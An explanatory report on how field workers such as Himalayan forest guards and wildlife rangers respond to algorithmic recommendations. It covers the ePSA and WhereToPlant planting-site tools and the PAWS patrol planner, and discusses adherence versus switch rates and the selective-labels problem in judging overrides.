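# How field workers respond to algorithmic recommendations and when they override them

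## What can a field worker do with a computer's recommendation?

A decision-support tool is software that gives a score, a ranking or a proposed action to a person who makes the final decision. Public agencies increasingly give these tools to field workers, people who work on site, such as forest guards, wildlife rangers, fire managers and inspectors. One tool may rate a hillside for tree planting, while another suggests a patrol route or ranks businesses for inspection. The worker is usually free to do something else. Researchers study how often workers take the advice, why they reject it, and whether the results are better when they do.

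A forest guard in Himachal Pradesh, a mountainous state in northern India, faced a simple version of this choice. *Planting trees at the right places* (Rana and Varshney, 2020) describes a phone app that divides the state into squares of about seven hectares and scores each one on how likely it is to support trees. The lowest class is "largely unsuitable". The guard, who worked in the Sangholi beat (the stretch of forest in one guard's charge), complained that the app had "totally rejected" a planting site. The guard estimated that about 90% of the ground could take trees and the rest was rock.

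A guard in that position can follow the rating and look for another site, as officials did at 11 sites in the state. The guard can also adapt the plan, such as by planting only the better part of the patch. Planting the whole patch despite the rating is an override, a decision that departs from a recommendation the worker has seen. Some officials avoided the app, which is non-use (deciding without consulting the tool) rather than an override. A guard at Bijlidhar learned of the app only after the saplings were in the ground, when it was too late to move them.

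All of these can look the same on a map. Overlaying the planted sites on the ratings will show trees on poorly rated land, but not whether a guard considered the advice and rejected it or never had it. Even the Sangholi case is uncertain, because it is unclear from the guard's account whether the rating came before or after the choice of site. Adaptation is even harder to identify. One divisional officer, whose site also got a poor rating, planted five of eight hectares. The officer had picked the area before the app's launch and did not attribute the reduction to the rating, although it looks like a compromise with the app.

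When the decision is a quantity, researchers can measure how far a worker partly follows a recommendation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, which is the degree to which people shift their first answer toward the advice. If a guard means to plant eight hectares, is advised to plant two and settles on five, the guard has moved halfway, and the weight of advice is 0.5.

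### Discretion and what workers use it for

Discretion is the freedom an organisation leaves a worker to choose among actions. The standard account comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that front-line public servants in effect make policy. The teachers, police officers, social workers and legal-aid lawyers he described have caseloads too large, and instructions too vague, to treat every case on its merits. They rely on routines and rationing instead, and these daily habits add up to the policy the public experiences.

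The account also applies fairly well to forests. In Mongabay-India's *A machine learning powered chatbot to guide tree plantation in the Himalayas* (2026), Pushpendra Rana, the forest officer who co-wrote the 2020 paper, explained that a divisional officer passes planting money to range officers, who split it among 10 to 12 beats. Even when the government has set a target in hectares, the guards in each beat choose where to plant, which Rana described as "an ad-hoc decision".

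A worker's discretion can vary from case to case. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied office staff who used a risk score to help screen calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Regulations required staff to investigate any call about bodily injury or sexual abuse, so they had no discretion in those cases. If the tool flagged a case as very high risk, they needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate. They could decide the remaining cases themselves. Despite the approval rule, the office investigated only 66% of the flagged cases.

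*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has a limited number of overrides and must decide whether to use one now or save it for a stronger case. The worker should override only when the gain exceeds the value of saving the override. With two cases and one override left, that value is the average gain the worker can expect from still having the override for the last case. Records from homelessness services in St. Louis fit the idea loosely. Caseworkers, again office staff, departed from the usual assignment in favour of a type of housing more often when recent exits had freed places in it. But the paper reconstructs the usual assignment from past decisions. The caseworkers had not been shown it as a recommendation, so their departures were not strictly overrides.

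The main argument for leaving workers any discretion is that they have private information, meaning knowledge about a case that is not in the tool's data. The Sangholi guard, for example, knew where the rocks were on the slope. In their review, *Trustworthy Predictive Algorithms for Complex Forest System Decision-Making*, Rana and Varshney (2021) argue that forestry involves a lot of such knowledge, because outcomes depend on local institutions and competing land uses that predictive models miss or simplify. Discretion also lets workers act on other motives. A guard who has a planting target to meet and no good land left may plant on a poorly rated slope despite agreeing with the rating.

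### Two opposite errors

Algorithm aversion is rejecting a computer's advice because it comes from a computer, even when it is more accurate. Some researchers use the term only for the loss of confidence in an algorithm after people see it make a mistake. Automation bias is the opposite error of accepting a computer's advice without enough checking, even when it is wrong.

De-Arteaga and colleagues split automation bias into two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a ranger ignores fresh snares because the patrol software marked the valley as low risk. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a guard plants on bare rock because the phone showed a high score.

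Nobody can diagnose either error from a single decision, because the same behaviour can have different causes. The Sangholi guard may reject a rating out of aversion, rejecting every rating on principle, or because the guard has walked the slope and found deep soil, which is ordinary competence. For a similar reason, whether workers follow a recommendation is a poor guide to whether they trust it. A call screener may believe a high risk score and still decline to investigate, because the agency recently looked into the same family or the caller supplied details that the score leaves out.

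### Why agreement is a poor measure of influence

The adherence rate is the share of recommendations that match what the worker finally did. It is the easiest figure for agencies to produce because it requires only a log of the advice and a log of the actions. But it includes every case in which the worker would have done the same thing without the tool.

Suppose a guard and a tool each judge 100 sites, and they agree on 70 before the guard sees the tool's recommendations. On the other 30, the guard switches to the recommendation 6 times. The final decisions match the tool's on 76 sites, so the adherence rate is 76%. The switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the worker moves to the tool's recommendation, is 6 out of 30, or 20%. A second guard might have the same adherence rate but a very different switch rate.

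| | First guard | Second guard |
|---|---|---|
| Sites where guard and tool agree at the outset | 70 | 40 |
| Sites where they disagree | 30 | 60 |
| Switches to the tool's recommendation | 6 | 36 |
| Adherence rate | 76% | 76% |
| Switch rate | 20% | 60% |

The tool changed six decisions in the first district and 36 in the second, but a manager who looks only at adherence would report the two districts as equal.

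Laboratory researchers use both measures under other names, and their definitions vary. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) gives the same two formulas and calls them the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, describe the switch fraction as a percentage of decisions, without limiting it to cases of initial disagreement. By that definition, the first guard's figure would be 6% instead of 20%, so anyone comparing studies has to check what each one divides by. Raees and Papangelis also warn that a person may agree with the system only because both would have made the same choice anyway. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports both fractions, but for a similar reason its measures of whether people relied on the system appropriately cover only cases of initial disagreement.

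An experiment in a real courtroom produced numbers close to the made-up ones. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment, which took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, with a judge, who counts as office staff. For each arrested person, a formula recommended either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. Clerks showed the judge the recommendation only if the case number was even, and the judge could "accept or modify or ignore" it. The judge also had private information, including a police officer's sworn account of the incident. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the cases where the judge had not seen it and 75.5% of the cases where the judge had.

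Most of that 75.5% agreement would have occurred without the advice. Dividing the gain of 5.6 points by the 30.1% of cases in which the unaided judge departed from the formula gives a net switch rate of about 19%. This figure is rough because the gain has a standard error of 2.0 points, which makes the data compatible with a true rate from about 6% to about 32%. It also comes from comparing two groups of cases, so it cannot show which decisions changed. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on this work, that nobody can observe how the same official would have decided the same case without the advice.

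### Selective labels

Judging whether a worker was wise to override a recommendation requires knowing the outcome of the option the worker rejected, which is usually unavailable. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which they can observe outcomes only for the cases acted on.

Suppose an inspector has time to visit 20 sawmills, and a tool recommends 20. The inspector visits 12 of them and replaces the other 8 with different mills, finding 4 violations at the replacements. Whether the overrides helped depends on the 8 recommended mills that nobody visited. If all 8 were clean, the inspector found 4 more violations by overriding the tool, but if they had one violation each, the inspector found 4 fewer.

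The 12 recommended mills that the inspector visited may be a poor guide to the 8 that the inspector skipped, because the inspector had a reason for skipping them. The inspector may have known, for example, that several of the 8 had shut for the season. So even if half of the 12 had violations, we can't assume that half of the 8 did too and conclude that the overrides made no difference. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this as a further complication that arises when the decision-maker sees information missing from the recorded data. Such private information is the best reason to permit overrides, but it also makes them much harder to judge.

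The term "selective labels" goes back to Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive well beyond criminal justice, especially where earlier decisions screen people in or out. D'Amour encountered it in microlending to small businesses and individuals. Repayment records showed who was right when a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but not when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, because that loan was never made.

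Forestry has the same gap. According to Rana and Varshney, official records in Himachal Pradesh cover the sites that rangers chose for planting and usually omit the ones they rejected. An inspectorate could visit a random handful of the skipped sawmills and have an answer within weeks, but a forest department would have to plant trees on land its staff had turned down and then wait several years.

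### What a good study records

To tell whether advice influenced a worker's choice or merely matched it, and whether an override was good or bad, a study needs four records for each case: the worker's choice before the advice, the advice, the final choice and the outcome. Agencies are least likely to have a reason to keep the first. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of reliance on that initial choice, because a comparison with the best possible combination of human and machine knowledge requires the person's own prediction.

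The outcome of a switch matters just as much, but the switch rate doesn't measure it. A guard who leaves a good site for a bad one because of a wrong rating counts the same as a guard who leaves a bad site for a good one because of a correct rating.

Experimenters have largely solved the recording problem. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants decided first, then saw the advice, and then could revise their decision. However, 20 of the 22 also used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise, so the cleanest measurements come from people who had little private information to add to the advice. Deciding first may also change how people respond to the advice, since a guard who has written down a choice of site could be slower to give it up.

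The Dane County clerks withheld the advice at random, which removes the need to ask people for a first choice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses similar comparisons where first choices are missing. It treats the share of unadvised people who disagree with the system on a case as the most that advice could shift, then measures what fraction of that share shifted in the advised group. The method needs a group without advice, and there is none when everyone can use the tool. In Himachal Pradesh, a chatbot now rates planting sites from "no chance" to "high chance". Mongabay-India reports that users post its analysis to a WhatsApp group with photographs and a note on whether they agree. They write the note after seeing the score, so it cannot show which site they would have picked without the chatbot.

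## How did forest guards respond to a tree-planting app?

The app that rejected the Sangholi guard's site was the e-Plantation Site Assistant, or ePSA. Pushpendra Rana of the Indian Forest Service and Lav Varshney, an engineer at the University of Illinois, built it for Himachal Pradesh, where the government had spent about $248 million on tree planting since 2002. Forest officials began trying it on their phones in 2020. Rana and Varshney reported that most of the users they surveyed agreed with the app's ratings, and that most sites planted that year were on land it rated poorly. Neither result shows how often guards followed its advice.

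### How the app rates a site

Rana and Varshney first tried to train a machine-learning model to choose planting sites, but the official records were too poor. They left out the sites that rangers had rejected and did not give the exact location of past plantings. The developers also worried that officials would "game the system" by omitting some areas. They therefore built most of the app from written rules, using guidance from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the knowledge of field staff.

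Each of the app's 795,826 squares is 265 metres on a side, or about seven hectares. A typical plantation covers three to five hectares, so a suitable square should have room for one. The app gives excluded squares a score of zero. Its rules exclude grassland, high pasture, farmland, snow, roads and land that villagers use heavily, as well as "natural blanks", places that have been bare for so long that trees probably can't grow there.

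Every other square gets a score out of 100:

final score = 0.9 × expert-rule score + 0.1 × machine-learning score

Half of the available points depend on how much of the square is already open forest, where the canopy covers 10–40% of the ground, or moderately dense forest, where it covers 40–70%. Most of the remaining points depend on slope, the direction the slope faces, elevation, soil, distance from the nearest village and recent changes in forest cover.

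The machine-learning score comes from a model that predicts whether a forest compartment, the smallest unit the department manages, will lose tree cover. Rana and Varshney built it with data on changes in tree cover across 16,674 compartments from 2003 to 2015. The model was only moderately accurate. About 63% of the compartments it flagged had lost cover, and it missed 43% of the compartments that had lost cover.

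The final score puts the square in one of four classes:

| Class | Final score | Share of the state's area | Average share under open forest | Average share under moderately dense forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largely unsuitable | 0 | 68.5% | 5% | 4% |
| Low suitability | Above 0, up to 40 | 15.7% | 7% | 12% |
| Medium suitability | Above 40, up to 70 | 14.1% | 25% | 53% |
| High suitability | Above 70 | 1.7% | 77% | 22% |

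Suppose a square has an expert-rule score of 42, which contributes 37.8 points to its total. A machine-learning score of 10 brings the total to 38.8, which is low suitability, while a score of 90 brings it to 46.8, which is medium. If the expert-rule score is 60, it contributes 54 points, and the same two machine-learning scores give totals of 55 and 63, both of which are medium.

Machine learning can add at most 10 points, so it can change a square's class only if the expert-rule score is close to a threshold, between about 33 and 44 or about 67 and 78. A guard who rejected an ePSA rating was mostly disagreeing with rules that other foresters would recognise, although the guard may not have known that from the phone.

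The developers chose the 90:10 split by trying each mix in steps of 10% and comparing the results with the Forest Service's own estimates of how much land could support trees. The totals were close, at 17,559 square kilometres for the app and about 18,144 for the Forest Service. Testing which mix best predicted tree growth would have been better, but it would have meant planting trees and waiting years.

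However, the total is a weak reason to prefer 90:10. The share of the state scoring zero was 68.46% for every mix that gave machine learning any weight, so a 50:50 split would have matched the total equally well. The mixes differed only in how they divided the remaining land between low, medium and high suitability. The comparison also did not test whether trees grow better on highly rated squares, so a guard who doubted a rating had no past results to check it against.

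### What officials told the researchers

In September 2020, Rana and Varshney surveyed 30 officials by phone, chosen at random from the 201 who had used the app. They counted 26 as fully agreeing with its recommendations and 4 as disagreeing. With a sample this small, the true share of users who agreed could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%.

Some comments support the ratings. A divisional officer in Sangrah had tried the app at several locations and found that it gave medium ratings on good soil and lower ones on rocky patches. A guard at Mangwal thought it would help because guards usually decide alone and "do not pay attention to site factors while planting trees".

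Other comments suggest that 26 may be too high a count of satisfied officials. The researchers put the Bijlidhar guard, who had learned of the app too late to move the saplings, in the satisfied group. The guard called the app good but said it kept rating sites as unsuitable, even though deodar (Himalayan cedar) was doing well nearby. Several satisfied officials mainly praised features unrelated to the site ratings, such as automatic coordinates and sending photos to their superiors.

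Rana's involvement in the survey could also have affected the answers, because he was a serving forest officer and had built the app. The interviewers did not reveal his identity, and none of the officials worked directly under him, which should have reduced the pressure to be polite. But the officials' own department had given them the app, and junior staff may still have been reluctant to criticise it.

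Officials moved 11 planting sites because of the app's advice, which is the most direct evidence that they acted on its ratings rather than just agreeing with them. Rana and Varshney call this "a significant fraction", given the prestige of forest officers in India and the tendency of people in such professions to trust their own judgement. It isn't clear which total they mean. If the 11 sites belonged to the 30 officials in the survey, with one site each, more than a third of the sites moved. If they came from all 201 users, again with one site each, about 5% moved. The 11 sites were less than 1% of all those planted in the state that season.

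Rana and Varshney do not report how many sites officials and the app initially disagreed on, so these figures do not show how often officials switched to the app's recommendation when they disagreed with it. If they 

disagreed on 15 sites, moving 11 would mean that officials usually deferred to the app, but if they disagreed on 150, it would mean that they usually overrode it.

### Did the app favour land that already had trees?

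The four officials who disagreed had specific complaints about their sites. The Sangholi guard thought the app had rejected a whole patch because of a small area of rock. A guard at Gharanu said land the app rated unsuitable had once been a forest of chir pine, a common tree in the lower Himalayas. The divisional officer responsible for the Danoghat site said workers had already cleared it of lantana, an invasive shrub, and that it was fit for planting.

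A guard from the Aund beat, in the Nurpur division, said the app gave high ratings to "pockets where there are already good tree cover" and poor ratings to places without it. The app had also rejected a burnt pine plantation and some sites where planted trees were surviving well.

The guard was right about the pattern. On average, land in the high-suitability class is 77% open forest and 22% moderately dense forest, so almost all of it already has trees. The formula makes this nearly inevitable, because a bare square where forest cover has not changed can score at most about 34 of the 100 points, which is low suitability. Slope, direction, elevation, soil and distance from villages account for 24 of those points, and machine learning accounts for the other 10.

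Scoring land this way is defensible because trees on a site are good evidence that trees can grow there, and satellites can measure trees more easily than soil. In open forest, at least 60% of the ground is also free of canopy. Rana and Varshney regard such forest as promising land for planting unless rock or some other natural limit has kept it open.

The app gives sites points for existing tree cover, which is a poor guide to whether they need more trees. It can also be misleading after a fire, when a site loses the cover that earned it points even though its soil may still be suitable. The Aund and Gharanu guards' knowledge of what had grown on their land is a good example of private information. Rana and Varshney accept that the app would need continual updates to account for fires, floods, disease and construction.

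Rana's later work supports part of the complaint. In *Predicting wasteful spending in tree planting programs in Indian Himalaya*, Rana, Fleischman and colleagues (2022) count planting in forests with more than 40% canopy cover as probably unnecessary. On average, 53% of the land ePSA rates as medium-suitability is moderately dense forest, which has canopy cover above that limit. A guard who followed the app to a medium-rated site could easily end up planting where the app's developer later considered planting probably unnecessary.

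Rana and colleagues acknowledge that planting in denser forest can be useful, for example to fill gaps or add new species. But they doubt this explains much of the planting in Himachal Pradesh, because the state has banned commercial felling and mostly plants species that are already common. If they are right, the app needed to identify where extra trees would make a difference, which is harder than identifying where trees can grow.

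### Why the 2020 plantings are not an override rate

Rana and Varshney also looked up the ratings of 1,546 sites from the 2020 monsoon season, when most planting in the state takes place. About two thirds of the sites were in the two lowest classes, with 392 rated largely unsuitable and 627 rated low. Another 513 were rated medium and 14 were rated high.

Most of the officials had never seen a rating, so this does not mean that guards overrode the app two thirds of the time. COVID-19 restrictions delayed the launch, and only 201 of about 1,000 intended users had tried the app by the time of the study. Even some users, such as the Bijlidhar guard and the officer responsible for Danoghat, saw a rating only after making their choice.

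The mix of ratings among the planted sites is close to what it would be if officials had ignored the ratings. Of the land that scored above zero, 50% by area was rated low, 45% medium and 5% high. Of the planted sites that scored above zero, 54% were rated low, 44% medium and 1% high. The comparison is rough because officials can't plant on every square, and some of the highest-rated squares may have had little room for more trees. Still, there is no sign that officials were independently choosing the places the app rated highly.

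The ratings could also be wrong. On average, about a quarter of the land at the 392 sites in the lowest class was open or moderately dense forest. That much forest is worth about 12 points under the scoring rules, so the sites' score of zero must have come from an exclusion rule, such as the one for heavy use by villagers. More than three quarters of these sites had a village within a kilometre. A guard who knew that the villagers wanted the trees and would keep their animals out might have had a good reason to plant there.

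So the 2020 figures are best treated as a baseline for where the department planted when few people had the app's advice. Researchers could have compared them with a later season when the app was widely used, but no such comparison seems to have been published.

### Planting targets and other reasons for non-use

Some officials avoided ePSA and kept planting on sites it rated unsuitable. Rana and Varshney mainly blame how the department sets and rewards work. Governments and donors judge officials by how many trees they plant and how many hectares they cover, and officials compete on these numbers. The planting rules are the same across the state, whatever the condition of the site, and a poor rating does not lower a guard's target.

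The scarcity of good land makes this worse. Only 1.7% of the state, about 93,500 hectares, is in the high-suitability class. That is enough for six years of planting at the 15,000 hectares a year the department planned from 2021. But the department divides its planting money among local beats, and a guard can't use a good slope in another guard's beat. The officer responsible for Danoghat said most of the land available there was rocky. Useful advice for a guard in this position would be to plant less or do something else, but the app could only rate the land.

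Rana and Varshney also suggest that officials have a financial interest in planting and in building check dams, small barriers that slow erosion. They say these interests lead officials to neglect less visible work such as preventing fires, managing grazing and helping forests regrow from their own seedlings. If so, an app that steered officials away from planting would threaten projects they wanted, however accurate it was.

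Much of this account relies on earlier research by Forrest Fleischman, who studied forest departments in central India. In *Why do Foresters Plant Trees?* (2014), Fleischman found that officials in parts of Maharashtra and Andhra Pradesh succeeded in getting trees planted, but that the planting did not protect ecosystems or reduce poverty. He attributed this to a mixture of self-interest and professional ideas about what a forester ought to do. Those ideas can lead a guard to plant on a poor slope because planting trees is the job, with no thought of personal gain.

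A later review, Fleischman's *Understanding India's forest bureaucracy* (2016), is also less cynical about forest officials. Fleischman linked innovation and excellent work to foresters' desire to show they were good at their profession. He traced many failures to outside direction or to internal rules that did not suit the problem. Such foresters might welcome a tool that helped them choose better sites, if the department let them act on it.

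None of this research directly tests why officials avoided ePSA. Fleischman's fieldwork took place in other states and before the app existed. The phone survey included only people who had used the app, so it left out the roughly 800 intended users who hadn't. Some officials may have avoided the app or stopped using it for practical reasons, without objecting to its advice. Users complained that it crashed when they uploaded photos and did not work offline. Some wanted to have it about two months before planting began, so that they could look for alternative sites.

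Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing guards who had the same target but different amounts of good land. If targets and scarcity were the main problem, guards with plenty of good land should have followed the app more often. If they ignored it as often as other guards, distrust, habit or technical problems would be more likely. Researchers could also relax the target for some randomly chosen beats and see whether their guards moved away from poorly rated sites.

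Some indirect evidence suggests that planting works better when planning comes before the target. Mongabay-India's *Why India's tree planting programmes are falling short* (2026) describes a study of eight government programmes and their effects on trees outside forests. Only a programme for planting trees on farms had a strong positive association with tree cover. States had to assess their needs before they could receive its funding. But unlike the others, the programme also paid farmers to grow trees they could use, so the planning may not explain the association.

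In the same article, Rana called the usual approach of setting annual targets without regard to local conditions "rigid" and "target-driven". The pressure to meet targets is unlikely to ease soon. When ePSA came out, Himachal Pradesh aimed to have 30% of its area under forest by 2030. By August 2026 it had raised that goal to 32%, according to Prashar, in *Can Mission-32 secure Himachal Pradesh's Himalayan future in a warming world?*. Eos' *The limits to tree planting in the Indian Himalayas* reported in 2023 that, by Rana's own model, only about a third of the state could feasibly be under forest, which is close to the new goal.

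### How much money do bad sites waste?

Advice about planting sites is more useful if the department's usual choices are poor. Rana and colleagues tried to estimate the financial cost of those choices. They used records of 2,024 plantations from 2016 to 2019, which became available only because a state legislator had asked about the spending. They then combined several machine-learning models to predict which forest areas would lose tree cover.

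About 60% of the $5.67 million spent on these plantations had gone to areas where the predicted chance of losing cover was above 50%. The researchers expected the state to spend $167 million on planting between 2020 and 2030, and projected that about $100 million of it would be wasted if the same share went to such areas. They blamed planting targets, which reward officials for the area they plant and offer little guidance on where to plant.

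The $100 million figure is very uncertain. The combined model was right 64% of the time, and it wrongly flagged half of the areas that had not lost cover. The researchers also lacked the plantations' boundaries, so they made predictions for the larger forest areas around them. Changes in cover across those areas may not show whether the saplings survived, because a road or a fire elsewhere in the forest can reduce cover and the growth of other trees can increase it.

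In their projection, the researchers also assumed that planting would expand to 15,000 hectares a year from 2021. The records available for the 2025 monsoon season cover only about 3,000 hectares, according to Mongabay-India. Unless these records are badly incomplete, the state is spending less than the researchers expected, and the total waste would be smaller even if they were right about the share of spending wasted.

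Evidence from older plantations is more encouraging, at least about tree cover. Rana, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning to uncover synergies between forest restoration and livelihood support*, studied 377 government plantations in Kangra, a district of Himachal Pradesh. Satellite data showed that forest cover increased on 279 of them (74%) between 2001 and 2017. Some of that growth would have come from trees that were already there or that seeded themselves, so the increase does not prove that the planting worked. But it does weaken the assumption that most plantations lose cover.

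The Kangra study also surveyed households about their use of each plantation for fodder, grazing, wild food and timber. By this measure, 129 of the 377 plantations provided high benefits, and just under a quarter combined high benefits with an increase in forest cover. ePSA's score does not measure these benefits. A guard who rejects a highly rated site because villagers graze animals there may be making a good decision, even if trees would grow well on it.

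### WhereToPlant, the successor

ePSA's developers continued to describe it cautiously. The journal version of their work, *Exploring limits to tree planting as a natural climate solution* (2023), refers to an "initial deployment" that suggests the system's "potential utility". Meenakshi Kapoor, an environmental policy researcher in Himachal Pradesh, told Eos that rangers using the app should also consider who owns the land, how people use it and which species would suit it.

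Rana has since worked with RootIQ Labs, an AI company in New Delhi, on a successor called WhereToPlant, the chatbot that now rates sites in Himachal Pradesh. Users send it their location on Telegram, and it replies with a star rating and an estimated chance that saplings will survive. Forest officials, village women's groups and youth clubs all use it.

WhereToPlant keeps the seven-hectare squares but relies much more on machine learning. ePSA based only 10% of its score on machine learning because its developers did not trust the available data enough to give it more weight. WhereToPlant combines seven machine-learning models, which use more than 300 measures of soil, climate, terrain and past vegetation. The developers have not publicly explained how they overcame the earlier data problems, especially the lack of records on rejected sites.

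Rana told Mongabay-India that the tool is 87% accurate. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which sites he tested it on and how he defined survival. If saplings failed at 80% of the test sites, a tool that predicted failure everywhere would be 80% accurate but useless for choosing between sites. A more helpful test would compare survival on sites with high and low ratings, ideally using plantations that were not in the models' training data.

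More is known about how widely people used the app. In the 2025 season, the forest department planted roughly 3,000 hectares, and WhereToPlant guided the choice of more than 500 of them, spread over more than 250 sites. That share, about one sixth, could change because officials are still compiling district records. The guided sites averaged about two hectares, compared with 5.5 hectares for the government plantations in the 2022 study, perhaps partly because community groups planted many of the small ones.

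The figure of 500 hectares measures use of the tool but is weak evidence of its influence. "Guided" could mean that the chatbot led people to a new site, or that it gave a good rating to one they had already picked. It is also unclear whether the total includes sites where users planted despite a poor rating. For the other 2,500 hectares, there is no way to tell whether officials rejected the chatbot's advice or never asked for it. As with ePSA in 2020, officials may have done most of the planting without consulting the tool.

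Unlike the 2020 survey, WhereToPlant collects users' opinions of individual ratings. Users post notes and photographs on WhatsApp, and the developers use them to improve the models. This could help the developers find errors such as the burnt plantation at Aund, because guards can photograph and describe what satellites missed.

Treating agreement as proof that a rating was correct is risky. If guards often believe that rocky slopes are better than they are, a model trained on their notes will repeat the mistake, and guards will agree with it more often even though tree survival has not improved. People who distrust the tool may also stop using it, leaving mostly satisfied users. The developers could avoid both problems by recording survival at every site, including those where the user disagreed.

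The newer tool has also begun to address which species to plant. Debojyoti Chakraborty, a forest scientist in Austria who has worked on similar tools, told Mongabay-India that a decision based only on survival is "not so useful". Rana agreed that choosing the right species was as important as choosing the right place. In July 2026, Hindustan Times' *Himachal turns to AI to boost green cover* described a companion tool, WhatToPlant, which recommends native species likely to survive at a site. This could make the advice more acceptable to guards whose land suits some trees but not others.

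Rana told Mongabay-India that wider adoption would require more community participation and "better supervision" of staff, so he does not expect better software to be enough. Closer supervision could get more guards to open the chatbot. But if those guards still have to meet a planting target on poor land, they may just override its recommendations instead of not using it.

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an evaluation of whether trees survive better on sites chosen with either tool. There is also no published data on how often WhereToPlant's users disagreed with a rating, or what they did next. The saplings from the 2025 season are now in their second year, so the department could start by revisiting the 250 or so guided sites. Any plots that users planted despite a poor rating from the chatbot would be especially useful, because they would show whether the users were right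 to override it.

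## Do wildlife rangers follow suggested patrol routes?

Patrol tools are easier to test than tools that recommend planting sites, because a ranger finds out during the patrol whether a suggested route leads to any snares, while a forest guard may wait years to learn whether a site was a good choice. Researchers have run several field tests of PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), which the computer scientist Milind Tambe launched in 2013. Patrollers in Malaysia rejected its early routes because of the terrain, so the developers redesigned the routes. Later tests in Uganda and Cambodia showed that PAWS can identify places where rangers are more likely to find signs of poaching. None of the tests measured how often rangers would choose its suggestions over their own plans.

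### How PAWS works

PAWS starts with records of past patrols. Rangers carry GPS devices and log the snares, campsites, cartridges and animals they find. Many parks keep these logs in SMART (Spatial Monitoring and Reporting Tool), patrol software from a group of conservation organisations. More than 800 protected areas were using it by 2019.

Next, PAWS divides the park into one-kilometre squares and estimates the chance that rangers will find signs of poaching in each. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes a version trained on three years of records. It relates past finds to features such as slope, rivers, roads, villages and animal density, and to how much rangers patrolled the square in the previous period, because patrols may deter poachers. The estimate also depends on how far rangers will walk within the square. In some squares it soon levels off as that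 distance increases, so more patrolling there would add little.

Finally, PAWS proposes patrols that start and end at a patrol post, stay within a set length and give the highest expected number of finds. The 2019 version marks down squares where the prediction is uncertain:

value of a square = chance of a find × (1 − caution × uncertainty)

Caution and uncertainty both range from 0 to 1, and the park sets the level of caution. Suppose one square has a 30% chance of a find and an uncertainty of 0.5, while another has a 20% chance and an uncertainty of 0.1. The first square is worth more when caution is 0 (0.30 against 0.20), but the second is worth more when caution is 1 (0.18 against 0.15).

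Xu and colleagues calculated that allowing for uncertainty when planning patrols would increase the detection of snares by an average of 30%. No rangers walked the patrols planned with and without this allowance to compare them. The researchers also scored both sets with the formula that includes the uncertainty discount, so the patrols designed to do well on that formula were almost certain to score higher.

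### Why patrol records are biased

Rangers can record poaching only in the places they visit, which is another case of selective labels. In Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park, for example, rangers had rarely patrolled the southeast, partly because it has few large mammals and lacks patrol posts. A model that treats these records as complete may predict that poaching happens mostly where rangers already go. If rangers follow its recommendations, they will collect still more records from the same places.

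Records of finding nothing are also unreliable. A snare proves that a poacher was there, but a ranger who reports no snares may have walked past one hidden in the grass. In Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, rangers patrol by motorbike, which makes snares even easier to miss. Only 0.36% of the Srepok records showed poaching, compared with 14.3% in Murchison Falls.

To deal with missed snares, the developers train several models and combine their predictions. For each model, they exclude "nothing found" records from squares where rangers walked less than a certain distance, but keep every record of a find. This makes the remaining records more trustworthy, but adds no data for squares that nobody visited. The uncertainty discount could make those gaps worse, because a cautious plan avoids the squares where the predictions are least certain. Xu and colleagues point out that a park could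 instead send rangers to those squares to gather data.

Tambe told Zewe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence helps rangers protect endangered wildlife*, that poor records could make the predictions in some parks "worse than just patrolling by intuition", and that the team was still working out when to tell rangers not to use them. Rangers in a park with poor records could therefore be right to override PAWS even if they can't name a specific mistake.

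### The routes that patrollers would not walk

Tambe told Zewe that rangers in Malaysia refused to follow the routes PAWS gave them. The frustrated team kept asking why the rangers didn't just walk straight from one point to the next. When the researchers visited the park, they saw that dense forest and steep slopes made this impossible, and that people preferred to follow riverbeds.

*PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) gives a more detailed account, in which patrollers overrode the suggested routes by changing them as they went. On the first Malaysian patrol, in November 2014, the route headed north over very steep ground, so the patrollers went northwest, where the slope was gentler. In an earlier three-day test in Uganda, a route went straight across a body of water, and the patrollers walked along the edge instead. Tambe may have been describing a different patrol or simplifying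 the story.

The overrides were also sensible and showed no sign of algorithm aversion. The patrollers needed little private information to see the problem, since an ordinary contour map would have shown it, but PAWS did not use one. *Deploying PAWS* (2016), by the same team, describes the severity of this flaw as "completely unanticipated".

The researchers joined patrols in the forest and rebuilt the route planner around what they called a street map. They divided each one-kilometre square into pieces 50 metres across and classified them by how easy they were to cross. They classed ridgelines and old patrol tracks as easy and lakes as inaccessible, and the planner ruled out slopes steeper than 30 degrees. The software then chose crossing points along the edges of the squares and connected them by the easiest paths, favouring ridges and streams. Animals and poachers use these features too,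 so the easier routes were also good places to look for snares.

The new planner measured distance by effort. On gentle slopes, it counted each kilometre of ascent as eight extra kilometres of flat walking, a rule used by hikers. A two-kilometre walk with a 250-metre climb therefore counted as four kilometres towards the daily limit of ten.

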